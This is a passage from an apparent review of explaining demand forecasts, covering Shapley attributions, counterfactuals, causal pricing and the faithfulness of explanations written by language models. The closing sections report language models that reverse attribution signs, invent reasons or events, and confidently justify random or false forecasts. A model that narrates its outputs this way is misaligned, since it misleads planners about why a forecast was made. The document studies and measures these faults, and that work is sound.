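Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version because an explanation should show how the output changes when someone sets an input. They distinguish the real weather from the weather value entered into the program, and their argument concerns only the entered value. Changing the entry from "hot" to "cool" lowers the forecast, whether or not heat makes people buy more water. A planner could easily miss this, since "interventional"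 suggests that the explanation predicts what will happen if the store intervenes.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs with both kinds, and replaced the ten highest-ranked inputs one by one with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which they call true to the model.

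In their second example, they simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover the 40. The observational ranking found more of them than the interventional one, because it shares credit among genes whose activity rises and falls together. They call this true to the data. But a model that spreads its weights over related inputs gave similar results with interventional values, and it trained in seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

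For the water store, Janzing and colleagues would tell the planner to ignore the poster, which is the right advice for checking what the forecast already includes. The observational values would show that posters and promotions occur together with high sales and that the data cannot separate their effects. This is a reason to test a poster on its own, because customers may be responding to the poster even though the model uses only the promotion.

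Neither version would give the 25 bottles. An explanation that is true to the data reflects associations in the recorded data, and festivals were not recorded. Chen and colleagues could recover causes because they had generated the drug response from recorded genes and random noise, with no hidden cause that also affected the genes. A store cannot be sure that no hidden cause affects both its sales and the inputs to its forecast.

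Both versions also face technical objections. Sarpong and Commey report Aas, Jullum and Løland's argument that interventional values can be implausibly large for closely related inputs, because calculating them creates unrealistic combinations of inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that observational values need an extra model of how the inputs are related.

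### Changing the input until the forecast changes

A counterfactual explanation starts from the forecast someone wants and looks for a small change in the inputs that would produce it. If the store has only 130 bottles and the manager wants a forecast no higher than that, either of two single changes is enough. A cool Saturday gives a forecast of exactly 130, and cancelling the promotion gives 110. Since 110 is lower than necessary, a search for the smallest change would return cooler weather.

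*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) introduced ForecastCF, which applies this idea to a series' own history. The user sets a lower and an upper limit for each future step. Starting from the real history, the program calculates how each past value would have to change to bring the forecast closer to those limits, then adjusts the values slightly. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds, stopping sooner if the whole forecast is within the limits. The method does not explicitly penalize large changes, so the altered history stays close to the real one mainly because the program starts there and stops early.

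Across six data sets (including banking, cash withdrawals and blood pressure) and four neural networks, between 56 and 100 per cent of the forecast steps ended up within the limits. This measures whether the program can move the model's forecast, not whether real demand would follow.

In Wang and colleagues' sales example, the program raises a forecast for the next 12 days by altering the past 14 days of sales. They call the result actionable because marketing campaigns or price changes could produce such changes in sales. But those 14 days are over, and no manager can change what was sold in them. For the water forecast to rise from 160 to 200, last Saturday's sales would have to have been 150 instead of 100. Someone could type 150 into the sales record, and the forecast would rise to 200 without the store selling any more water.

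Later methods restrict the search to things a company controls. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, changes only outside inputs such as advertising and can leave out those nobody controls, such as the weather. The method minimises the squared gap between the forecast and the target, plus a penalty for changing the inputs, which can differ by input and date. Kinjo applies it to past periods, mainly to look for causes of what happened. *ConTex* (2026) replaces the repeated search with a network that produces the altered series in one pass. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) notes that the choice of which inputs count as changeable can be subjective.

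A change that the manager can carry out may still not raise demand as predicted. Kinjo's method would find the advertising budget that raises the forecast to the target, but if the company has always advertised before busy weeks, the forecast rises with the budget partly because those weeks would have been busy anyway. Restricting the inputs to those the manager can change makes the advice possible to follow, but it doesn't make the model's estimates of price or advertising effects more accurate.

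### How researchers estimate the effect on demand

The most direct method is an experiment. In the early 1990s the Chicago chain Dominick's raised or lowered regular prices by 10 per cent across many categories in some of its stores. Volume changed by only about 3 per cent over the following 16 weeks, which implies an elasticity near −0.3. Iyer tried to check models against real customers using the public Dominick's data, but the files don't record which stores took part, so Iyer looked for stores whose prices had drifted from their neighbours' and compared the changes in sales at both. The estimated elasticity over eight weeks was −0.33. Applied to dates half a year earlier, when there had been no such price change, the same method gave −0.26, so the estimate is little better than noise.

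Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, tested a pricing system at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. The system forecasts sales at each possible discount with LightGBM and then picks the discount. In 23 tests across 12 countries, covering 6.2 million articles, they randomly assigned each article to the new system or the existing, partly manual method. Because they split articles instead of customers, two shoppers never saw different prices for the same item. Profit rose by 6 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 11 per cent), and sales did not change significantly.

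The experiment shows that the whole system earned more, but it doesn't show that the system's price effects were right. LightGBM treats the discount as an ordinary input, except that a deeper discount can never lower the forecast. The consumer goods company PepsiCo uses a similar device because its prices stay the same for long periods and leave little to learn from, according to *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026). Its model penalises any estimate in which a higher price increases a product's own sales. Such rules prevent absurd answers, but they also mean that a correct sign is not evidence that the model has learned the price effect.

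Experiments are expensive, so researchers also try to estimate the effect of a discount from ordinary sales records. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Zalando that does this with double machine learning, which has three steps. One model predicts demand without using the upcoming discount. Another predicts the discount the retailer would normally give in those circumstances. A third relates the unexpected part of the discount to the unexpected part of demand.

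Suppose the first two models predict a 20 per cent discount and sales of 150 bottles for some Saturday, but the store gives 30 per cent and sells 165 bottles. The extra 10 points of discount came with 15 extra bottles, or 1.5 bottles a point. The third model estimates the discount's effect from many such differences. This method removes the festival's influence only if the data record the festival. If the manager gave the extra discount because of an event missing from the data, the estimate is still too high.

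Schultz and colleagues first tested the method on about 4,500 simulated articles over 100 weeks, where the retailer cut prices on stock that was selling too slowly. For discounts that the retailer would not normally have chosen, the method's forecasts missed by 12.4 units on average, against 16.3 for an ordinary transformer. Its error in estimating the effect of price was 25.0, against 45.8 for the transformer. When they removed the model that predicts the discount, the error in the price effect rose to 89.1, so the method depends on that model.

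They then used Cyber Week, when Zalando's discounts are much deeper than usual. To create a change in pricing policy, they replaced earlier Cyber Weeks in the training data with other weeks for the same articles. The table shows Zalando's demand error, which gives more weight to expensive articles.

| Cyber Week | Earlier ones removed: causal model | Earlier ones removed: transformer | Earlier ones kept: causal model | Earlier ones kept: transformer |
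|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61.5 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| 2020 | 65.9 | 88.1 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| 2019 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 57.3 |

The causal model was much more accurate under unfamiliar discounts in two of the three years. When the transformer had been trained on earlier Cyber Weeks, it was more accurate every time. A company that chose its model by accuracy under its usual pricing would therefore have rejected the causal model.

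Hong and colleagues found a similar conflict in Dominick's data. For breakfast cereals, LightGBM had the lowest error, at 36.7 per cent of sales, but when they raised a product's price by 10 per cent, its forecast failed to fall in 16 per cent of cases. A version of double machine learning had a higher error, 44.2 per cent, but always forecast lower sales after the price increase. This result is less impressive than it looks because the method estimates its price effects for all products together, so it would tend to get the direction right for all of them or for none.

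Their simulated data give a better test because the true response is known. On these data, the causal method also used instruments, which are variables, such as the cost of supplies, that affect sales only by changing the price. Its estimate of the response to a price change was off by 4.6 per cent, close to the 4.2 per cent error that rounding alone would cause. LightGBM without instruments was off by 9.2 per cent.

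Giving LightGBM the instruments as ordinary inputs improved its forecasts but increased that miss to 15.3 per cent, which is worse than assuming that price has no effect. The formula above suggests why. Once the model has the cost of supplies as an input, most of the remaining price variation comes from the retailer's reaction to hidden demand. Price then becomes more useful for predicting demand, but the model's estimate of the effect of price becomes less accurate.

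Sometimes the records cannot support any estimate. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) proposes rules for deciding when a retailer may act on an estimate. In its simulations, when prices moved together with other inputs, the median estimate had the wrong sign. When demand influenced prices, the estimate was −0.10, while the true value was −1.19. The rules never permitted a price change in either case, but they permitted one in 94 per cent of runs with clean data. Even with clean data, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about half the time.

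### Which decisions need which number

To order stock for a promotion that will go ahead anyway, the store needs only a good forecast. It needs 160 bottles whether the festival or the promotion brings the customers. Grid operators scheduling generators and hospitals planning nurse shifts also need only a good forecast, because their schedules do not change how much power people use or how many patients arrive.

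JD.com uses its forecasts for decisions such as purchasing and placing stock in regional warehouses. Its staff can enter a campaign plan, and the forecast changes accordingly. Han and colleagues' model learned these responses from past sales. That suits a team preparing stock for a fixed plan, but a team that entered two plans and chose the one with the higher forecast would be using it as a pricing model.

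A manager deciding whether to run, cancel or deepen a promotion needs to know its causal effect on sales. Suppose a bottle earns the store 50 cents at the regular price and 35 cents on promotion. According to the model, the store would earn $56 from 160 bottles with the promotion and $55 from 110 bottles without it, so the manager keeps the promotion. But on a festival Saturday, the store would actually sell 135 bottles without the promotion and earn $67.50.

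The size of the effect matters less when a manager only has to rank promotions. In Iyer's data with demand-driven plans, keeping the half of the promoted weeks with the largest stated lift would have captured more than 99 per cent of the extra sales from the best possible half. But ordering extra stock to match the stated lift would have been wrong by 44 to 48 per cent of the true lift.

A manager who departs from the usual plan also needs to know the causal effect of the change to decide how much to order. If the manager cancels the festival promotion but the festival goes ahead, the store should prepare for demand of 135 bottles. The model's forecast is only 110 because it is based on Saturdays when there was no festival.

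## Explaining uncertainty and changes between forecast runs

Two stores could use the same formula and both get a forecast of 160 bottles of water, although one usually sells between 150 and 170 on such Saturdays and the other between 100 and 220. Their Shapley values would be identical, because these divide the difference between two forecasts, and neither forecast includes its likely error. But the stores should order different amounts. Under the ordering rule from the first section, a standard deviation of 12.6 bottles gives a stock target of 172, while one of 40 gives 199.

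### Forecasting and explaining a range

A quantile forecast is a number that demand should stay below with a stated probability. If the 90 per cent quantile is 176 bottles, the store should sell no more than that on nine such Saturdays out of ten. Training a model to predict this quantile penalises it nine times as much for each bottle it forecasts too low as for each bottle it forecasts too high. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles, so the 10 and 90 per cent quantiles enclose an 80 per cent interval. The stock target of 172 is the 83 per cent quantile, so a planner who reads an explanation of the forecast of 160 is not reading about the number that sets the order.

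Researchers can explain a forecast range by applying Shapley's formula to its width. Suppose a model forecasts both ends of the water store's range, and the width depends on the promotion and the heat as follows.

| Width of the interval, in bottles | Not hot | Hot |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 20 | 40 |
| Promotion | 22 | 50 |

The interval is 30 bottles wider than on a cool Saturday without a promotion. The heat accounts for 24 of those bottles (the average of 20 and 28) and the promotion for 6 (the average of 2 and 10). The promotion has the larger effect on the forecast itself, adding 40 of the extra 60 bottles, while the heat adds 20. A manager who wants a more certain forecast should therefore check the weather first.

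Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, apply this idea to conformal prediction, a way of adding intervals to almost any model. The developer sets aside some past data, measures the model's errors on it, and finds the size that, say, 90 per cent of the errors do not exceed. The interval extends that far above and below the forecast. In this basic form every interval has the same width, so an explanation of the width would be the same every Saturday. Other versions scale the interval by the typical error in similar conditions, or start from separate models of a low and a high quantile. Il Idrissi and colleagues also divide up the upper and lower ends separately, and a store that worries about empty shelves would want the explanation of the upper end.

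Their method handles a missing input by training a new model without it. Ten inputs would need 1,024 models, one for each combination, although sampling 20 of the possible orders in which inputs can be added reduces this to at most 200. As in the ROAR test, retraining means that the result may not match how the finished model uses each input. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists several other quantities that Shapley methods divide among inputs to explain uncertainty, including the model's errors and the variance of its predictions. Two such charts may therefore disagree because they explain different quantities.

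### Explaining 20,000 related forecasts

Manufacturers forecast many series at different levels, with lower-level series adding up to higher-level ones. The chemical company Dow has 20,022 series on eight levels, from single products in local areas to a whole industry in one country. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain forecasts for such a hierarchy. Scoring the influence of every series on every other would be slow and noisy, so the method computes scores only between neighbouring levels and multiplies them to link series further apart. If a product's history scores 0.5 for its region's forecast, and the region's history scores 0.4 for the industry's forecast, the product's history scores 0.2 for the industry's forecast.

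The shortcut took 124 seconds on the full Dow hierarchy, compared with 6,115 seconds for scoring all the series together. It assumes that influence passes through the levels in between, so it could miss the direct influence when a model uses one product's sales to forecast a product in another branch.

To explain uncertainty, Kamarthi and colleagues draw many samples from the model's forecast, calculate quantiles such as the 90th and 95th, and treat each as an ordinary single forecast, so that any existing explanation method works on it. All their quantiles are in the upper half, so the explanations show what could make demand high, which is useful for setting stock, but they do not explain the width of the whole range.

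To test the explanations, the researchers planted patterns in four data sets: Dow's monthly sales, Walmart's sales, Australian tourism and Wikipedia page views. The patterns were single waves, rising or falling runs of fast waves, and stretches with a tenth of the usual variance. They trained four forecasting models on the altered data and scored the explanations by how much they changed after the planting, so that the original patterns would not affect the score. The score is near zero if an explanation gives the planted pattern no more importance than the rest of the history. The table shows how the shortcut changed the scores in 36 tests on each data set, with different combinations of pattern, location and explanation method.

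| Data | Point forecasts: tests improved | Average gain | Quantile forecasts: tests improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 22 | 12.3% | 34 | 26.0% |
| Walmart | 24 | 8.0% | 29 | 18.1% |
| Tourism | 26 | 7.5% | 29 | 16.5% |
| Wikipedia | 26 | 10.7% | 31 | 25.3% |

The gains were larger when the researchers also planted patterns in external inputs, such as Dow's business indicators. In those tests, the shortcut raised the average score on Dow's data by 62 per cent. Even so, the explanations identified the right indicator for only 22 to 48 per cent of Dow forecasts, depending on the pattern and the explanation method, up from 16 to 39 per cent without the shortcut. A planner at Dow could not safely act on the top-ranked indicator.

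One of the paper's cases shows how a good explanation of uncertainty could help a planner. Dow stopped working with a major customer for some heating products, and the regular peaks in sales disappeared. Before the change, the model forecast more peaks with little uncertainty, and the explanation highlighted the earlier peaks. Afterwards, it forecast low sales with a wide range, and the explanation gave equal importance to months with and without peaks. A planner who knew that the customer had gone for good would have reason to ignore the upper part of the range. This kind of knowledge justifies an override, as discussed in the second section, but a wide interval alone would not have prompted the planner to use it.

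### Series that nobody can forecast well

A range may also be wide because past sales contain hardly any pattern. Forecastability is how predictable a series is from its own history, and researchers try to measure it before they train any model. A common measure, spectral predictability, treats the series as a sum of waves of different lengths. *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) defines it as

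score = 1 − H / log K, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

Here K is the number of waves, and each p is one wave's share of the series' total power. A wave's power measures how strongly the series varies at that wavelength. With eight waves, a series made of a single wave scores 1, one split evenly between two waves scores 0.67, and one spread evenly over all eight scores 0. The calculation takes seconds for a typical data set.

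In *Time Series Forecastability Measures*, Wang, Klee and Roos (2025) scored the forecastability of Walmart's daily sales at 0.37 for the total and an average of 0.25 for individual products. Across levels of the data, from totals to products, higher scores went with lower forecast errors, with a correlation of about −0.9 between score and error. Because this compares groups of series, it is weaker evidence that the score can tell a predictable product from an unpredictable one. Wang and colleagues suggest treating scores below 0.2 as a sign of low forecastability, but warn that the measure can be unreliable for short histories and for products with many days of zero sales.

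A fixed threshold is also a problem because even pure noise scores above zero unless the series is very long. Zhao and Ma therefore compare each series with random noise of the same length. They first remove the zeros recorded before the product went on sale, then flag the series if its score is close to or below that of the noise. In the Walmart data, all ten stores and all seven departments scored above the noise, but most single products did not.

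In the main test of 70 store-department series, the AutoGluon ensemble's forecasts were much less accurate for the series closest to noise. The surrogate also matched the ensemble less closely on these series, as noted earlier. Only four series were at or below the noise level, so there is least evidence about the kind of series the score is meant to identify.

Zhao and Ma propose using the score as a confidence rating or to filter out unreliable explanations. A strict filter would hide the explanations for 2,553 of the 3,049 Walmart products, or 84 per cent. It would also sometimes hide explanations that should be shown, because the score uses only past sales. If a store ran its water promotions on irregular dates, for example, sales could look like noise even though a model with the promotion calendar forecast them well.

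Low forecastability doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. The water formula's Shapley values are exact however erratic the real sales are. For a surrogate, the program can test faithfulness more directly by comparing the surrogate's forecast with the ensemble's for the same product and day, and it can withhold the chart when the gap is large. For an erratic product, a note that past sales are close to random and that the forecast is near their average would be more useful than a blank space, because it would give the planner a reason to leave the forecast alone.

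A retailer could also leave out the uninformative parts of an explanation. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that promotions contributed little to the forecasts of most series, so an explanation focused on promotions gave planners no information about those forecasts. The study's model also used only the last 90 days of sales, so it could not learn the effects of annual holidays. Attribution cannot reveal such a gap, so the screen would have to state it separately.

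### Why the forecast changed overnight

A planner who saw a forecast of 130 bottles yesterday and 164 today wants to know why it changed. Suppose the weather forecast turned from cool to hot, and the retailer also retrained the model overnight. Yesterday's model with today's weather gives 160, and the retrained model gives 164. So 30 bottles of the increase come from the weather and 4 from the retraining.

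Reversing the order of the two steps changes the answer. Suppose the retrained model forecasts 126 bottles for the cool Saturday with a promotion, where the old model forecast 130. Retraining lowers the forecast by 4 bottles, and the change in weather then raises it by 38.

| Order of the steps | Weather | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weather, then retraining | +30 | +4 | +34 |
| Retraining, then new weather | +38 | −4 | +34 |
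| Average | +34 | 0 | +34 |

The last row is the Shapley value with the model treated as one more input. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, give the general formula for the model's share:

½ × (new model − old model, both with old inputs) + ½ × (new model − old model, both with new inputs)

For the water store this is ½ × (126 − 130) + ½ × (164 − 160) = 0. The method needs only two runs besides the ones the planner has already seen, the old model with the new inputs and the new model with the old ones. But a planner could take the zero to mean that retraining had no effect, when the new model forecasts less for cool Saturdays and more for hot ones. For a daily screen, it may be better to always change the inputs first and say so in the label. The planner would then see what yesterday's model would have forecast from today's information,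 and how much the new model changes that forecast.

Banks also have to explain changes between forecast runs, on a larger scale, when they forecast loan losses. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe walk analysis, in which analysts replace one input at a time and rerun the system after each replacement. The results also depend on the order in which the inputs are replaced. With five changed inputs, averaging over all orders would take 30 runs beyond the two being compared.

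Some of those runs may be impossible. For example, the retrained water model can't use yesterday's inputs if it needs a column they lack. Mei and Lin advise treating such linked changes as one. They also list management's adjustments among the things that can change between runs. A demand planner would need to see these too, since part of the difference may be an override that someone made yesterday.

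*Delta-Audit* (2025) identifies where a retrained model differs from the old one by calculating the same attribution for both and subtracting one from the other. The difference could show that the promotion now counts for less and heat for more, provided that both attributions use the same reference.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) estimates economic growth in the current quarter and lists every data release that moved the estimate. In the week to April 5, 2019, the estimate for the first quarter rose from 1.31 to 1.40 per cent. One survey index of manufacturing jobs came in at 57.5, while the model had forecast 53.3. That difference of 4.2, multiplied by the index's weight of 0.013, added 0.055 percentage points to the estimate. The report separately lists the 0.064 points added by corrections to older data and the 0.004 added by changes to the model's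 parameters.

In this format, new data change the forecast only to the extent that they differ from what the model predicted. If an earlier run had predicted that the water store would sell 90 bottles last Saturday and it sold 100, the surprise of 10 would raise this Saturday's forecast by 8, a weight of 0.8. A boosted-tree model has no such fixed weights, so its developers would have to rerun it with the predicted figure in place of the actual one to measure the effect of the surprise.

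### What unstable forecasts cost

Forecasts may change between runs partly by chance, because training a neural network involves random steps, so two models trained on identical data can give different forecasts. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, trained several models ten times each on the same Walmart and Favorita data, changing only the random starting point. For each product and day, they divided the standard deviation of the ten forecasts by their average.

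For the four neural networks trained in this way, the typical result was 3 to 6 per cent. For the least stable tenth of forecasts, it was at least 7 to 19 per cent, depending on the model and the data. The AutoGluon ensemble stayed below 5 per cent for nine forecasts in ten. It was also the most accurate on the Walmart data, but less accurate than the others on Favorita.

The 4 bottles attributed to retraining in the water example are 2.5 per cent of 160, which is less than the typical random variation in those networks. A planner who saw "model update: +4" might look for a reason when there was none. A retailer could check whether a model effect is more than random variation by retraining the old model several times on the old data, and show the effect only when it is clearly larger than the variation between those runs. Klee and Xia leave open how much of the change from one planning cycle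 to the next comes from new data and how much from this randomness.

They also report that demand planners often value stable forecasts over small gains in accuracy, because large unexplained changes mean more manual work. In supply chains, a revised forecast can force a company to change orders it has already placed. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated this with a seller who orders three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a rising cost. They used two hypothetical forecasters with equal accuracy at every stage. One approached true demand steadily from one side, while the other jumped from too high to too low or from too low to too high.

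The seller earned 0.8 to 1.2 per cent more with the steady forecaster when profit margins were high, and 2.1 to 3.5 per cent more when they were low. If the seller waited and placed a single order at the end, the two forecasters were equally good, but profits were lower than with early ordering. The researchers chose the costs, so the percentages are illustrative, but the experiment shows that comparing forecasters on accuracy can miss a difference that affects profit.

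Companies can make forecasts more stable by averaging several models, or by penalising changes between updates during training. Van Belle and colleagues took the second approach and reduced instability with little loss of accuracy. They could also concentrate on the upper quantiles, which matter most for stock. People sometimes smooth forecasts by hand for the same reason. Van Belle and colleagues repeat a story from the economist William Nordhaus about a forecaster who smoothed his numbers because more accurate but jumpy ones would have upset his customers.

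If a store smooths its forecasts after the model has run, an attribution of the model's output no longer adds up to the number the planner sees. If the store averaged yesterday's forecast of 130 bottles with today's 160, the planner would see 145, but the attribution would still add up to 160. The explanation would need a line for the smoothing, −15 bottles. A planner who was sure of the hot weather could then see that the order was too low and why.

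## Explanations written by language models

A planner can read "160 bottles, because Saturday will be hot and water is on promotion" faster than a chart of positive and negative numbers. Large language models, which power chatbots, can write thousands of such notes a day. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which over 80 per cent of participants preferred technical explanations that ChatGPT had rewritten in ordinary language. But a fluent note can contain errors that are hard to notice, and the likely errors depend on what information the language model had.

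| What the language model does | What it receives | What would make the text faithful | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts attributions into words | Numbers that another program computed | The text matches the numbers, and the numbers match the forecasting model | A wrong sign or order, or an added reason |
| Supplies reasons for a finished forecast | Past sales and the forecast, sometimes with news | Removing the factor it names would change the forecast | An invented event, or a real one that the model never received |
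| Makes the forecast and explains it | Past sales and descriptions of events | Its own forecast depends on the factors it names | A factor that had no effect on its forecast |

### Putting attributions into words

For the water store, the language model would receive "promotion +40, heat +20, past sales +20" and turn this into a few sentences. *How good is my story?* (2024) introduced an automatic check in which a second language model reads the text and lists each input's rank and sign, and ordinary software compares the list with the original table. The check flagged all 60 texts generated from deliberately shuffled Shapley values. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts written by people, and 7 of those did contain mistakes.

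In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used such a check to correct the texts. Their 100 texts explained yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a student would pass an exam, and covered the four most important inputs for each. They started from the worst of four batches, in which 30 texts had at least one error. One text gave a student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4 and reversed the effect of weekend drinking. After Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the faulty texts twice from a list of errors, only 3 were still wrong. Asking another language model to improve the flow as well made the texts less accurate about the inputs' order of importance on four of the five data sets.

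The check covers only ranks, signs and values. One text explained that past exam failures lowered a student's chances because they indicate low engagement. The sign was right, but the attributions contained nothing about engagement. Similarly, "the promotion adds 40 bottles because families stock up for the holiday" would pass even if there were no holiday.

Language models also make more mistakes when an attribution is surprising. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that every model it tested stated at least 90 per cent of input values correctly on every data set. The models were less accurate about signs, which show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. In German credit data, some facts that sound bad, such as having no checking account, counted in the applicant's favour. Three such facts caused 43 per cent of the sign errors, because the language models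 gave the sign a reader would expect instead of the one in the attribution. When nothing in the data seemed to support a rejection, they made up a reason.

A language model could mislead a demand planner in the same way. Suppose a forecasting model has wrongly learned that higher prices raise water sales. An accurate chart would show "price +15", and the planner would suspect a fault. A language model might instead follow the usual pattern, in which higher prices reduce sales, and write that the price lowered the forecast, which would hide the fault.

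### Reasons for a finished forecast

A language model that sees only past sales and the forecast has no information about how the forecasting model works. Suppose the local news reports a half-marathon on Saturday, and the language model writes that the forecast is 160 because runners will buy water. The race may well raise sales, but the forecasting model has no input for it. A manager who believes the note will think the forecast already includes the runners and leave it at 160 instead of raising it. The language model should name only inputs that the forecasting model received, and a program should rerun the forecast without each named input to confirm its effect.

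Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) built a more careful version of this arrangement in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*. Their system uses analysts' old reports to learn which factors they usually discuss, such as unemployment, and collects current data and news on each. A program summarises the trends in the data, and a language model writes the explanation. They tested the system on the NASDAQ-100 share index and on freight rates. They scored the texts for readability, consistency and persuasiveness, but did not score whether the texts matched the forecasting model.

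Their consistency test compares each claim with general rules, such as that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot raise share prices. The test measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation would fail it if the forecasting model had learned the opposite. Persuasiveness can also improve without a matching gain in consistency. Adding news summaries raised the persuasiveness score from −0.72 to −0.60, while the contradiction rate stayed almost the same (0.087 and 0.086). Adding summaries of the data reduced the contradiction rate to 0.065.

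Analysts at the shipping-data company Vortexa compared texts by OpenAI's o3 model with texts by human analysts and liked both about equally. Of these 2026 studies, this one comes closest to a test with people who use forecasts at work, but it measured only which text they preferred.

Language models also make numerical mistakes when they work from the raw series. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) asked six models to explain features of 500 artificial series, such as the position and size of a spike. Only 13 to 38 per cent of the explanations were fully correct, depending on the model. The best model explained 98 per cent of single spikes correctly, but all six failed almost completely on changes in volatility.

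The same models did better at picking the correct explanation from three, with 41 to 84 per cent right. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models are more reliable as judges than as writers. Part of the difference comes from the tests, though, since a guess among three options is right 33 per cent of the time and a guessed explanation would almost never be right. When the models graded single explanations as correct, partly correct or wrong, two of the six scored 29 and 35 per cent, about the same as guessing. Most of the models were small or old, so newer ones may do better. It is still safer to have ordinary software calculate the numbers and use the language model only for the wording.

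### Can a reader predict the forecast from the text?

Aksu and colleagues proposed judging how well a text explains a forecasting model by whether a reader can use the text to predict the model's forecasts. They call this property simulatability and measure it in two ways, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the reader. The test does not require a correct explanation for comparison.

In the direct version, GPT-4 receives the past data and the explanation and predicts the forecast. The score is the gap between the prediction and the real forecast. But the text "the forecast is 160 bottles" would get a perfect score without explaining anything. The synthetic version addresses this by having GPT-4 write a program that generates a new series matching the explanation. The forecasting model forecasts this series, and GPT-4 predicts the result using the original explanation. An explanation such as "promotions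 add about 50 bottles on hot days" would still be useful for this prediction, but "the forecast is 160 bottles" would be little help.

The researchers tested five forecasting models on three collections of yearly series. The table shows some results of the direct test on tourism data. Each error is the gap between the two values divided by their average, so lower is better. DeepAR is a neural network and Moirai is a foundation model.

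| Forecasting model | No explanation | Explanation of a random forecast | Explanation of the real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.416 | 0.362 | 0.296 |
| DeepAR | 0.455 | 0.341 | 0.291 |
| Moirai | 0.666 | 0.536 | 0.523 |

Explanations of the real forecast gave the lowest error in all 15 combinations of model and data. But in 13 of them, an explanation of a random forecast produced more than half of the improvement. The texts also describe the trend and cycles in the past data, which probably helps the reader whatever the forecast is. So a good score in this test is only partial evidence that the text explains the model.

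Aksu and colleagues also compared how well different language models write explanations. GPT-4 wrote the most useful ones in most cases, although it may have had an advantage because it also read them. Vicuna-7b usually wrote better explanations than Llama2-70b, which has ten times as many parameters. The researchers conclude that skill with numbers matters more than size, since Vicuna-7b had done better in other tests of numerical reasoning. With only five language models, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. Explanations of simple statistical models were more useful than explanations of transformers.

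In a small study, participants drew forecasts for 20 series, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations that the automatic scores rated useful improved their accuracy by 5 per cent, and those rated not useful reduced it by 11 per cent. Agreement between the automatic ratings and people's results was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If "useful" and "not useful" were equally common, the ratings and results agreed about 71 per cent of the time. The series were short and had no other inputs, so the study did not test how well language models explain the effect of a promotion.

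### Explanations that work backwards

The random forecasts had no basis in the past data, yet the language model still wrote explanations for them. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, study a similar fault, which they call explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation starts from the output and justifies it, instead of tracing how the inputs led to it. They tested attribution methods such as SHAP on tables, images and short texts, not explanations written by language models. Their inversion score is

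score = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

R measures how closely changes in the attributions follow changes in the output. F is the average change in the output when each input is removed, weighted by the attributions. The score runs from 0 (no inversion) to 1. For SHAP on a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, R was 0.087 and F was 0.673, which gives a score of 0.24.

The researchers then changed an irrelevant input in the test data so that it closely tracked the correct answer. The model had not learned to use this input, so a good explanation should ignore it. But the score rose to 0.38, and the attributions' match with the known important inputs fell from 89 to 83 per cent. The score rose for every method they tested. For the water store, this would be like adding a column with Saturday's order. The store calculates the order from the forecast, so a chart that showed the order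 as a cause of the forecast would have the process backwards.

The rise in the score is more informative than its level because, as with the deletion scores, even an exact explanation can score badly when several inputs share the influence. For the water forecast, the exact Shapley values give an F of 37.5 bottles, or 0.47 of the 80 bottles to be explained, so the inversion score would be at least 0.37.

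Tan and colleagues propose a correction that changes each input slightly several times and shrinks the attributions that vary most. The correction lowered the random forest's score from 0.24 to 0.14. But it reduced the rise caused by the planted input by only 1.8 points out of 100 on average, and the shrunken attributions no longer add up to the forecast.

A company can test a language model for the same fault by giving it a false forecast, such as 90 bottles when the real forecast is 160. If the language model explains the 90 just as confidently, its explanation of the 160 is not evidence of how the forecasting model works.

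### When the language model makes the forecast

A language model that makes a forecast could in principle describe its own reasons. *TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models do, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received recent data and a description of an event, predicted the response and explained its prediction. In the traffic tests, the data came from road sensors near an incident, and the model chose one of three levels of response.

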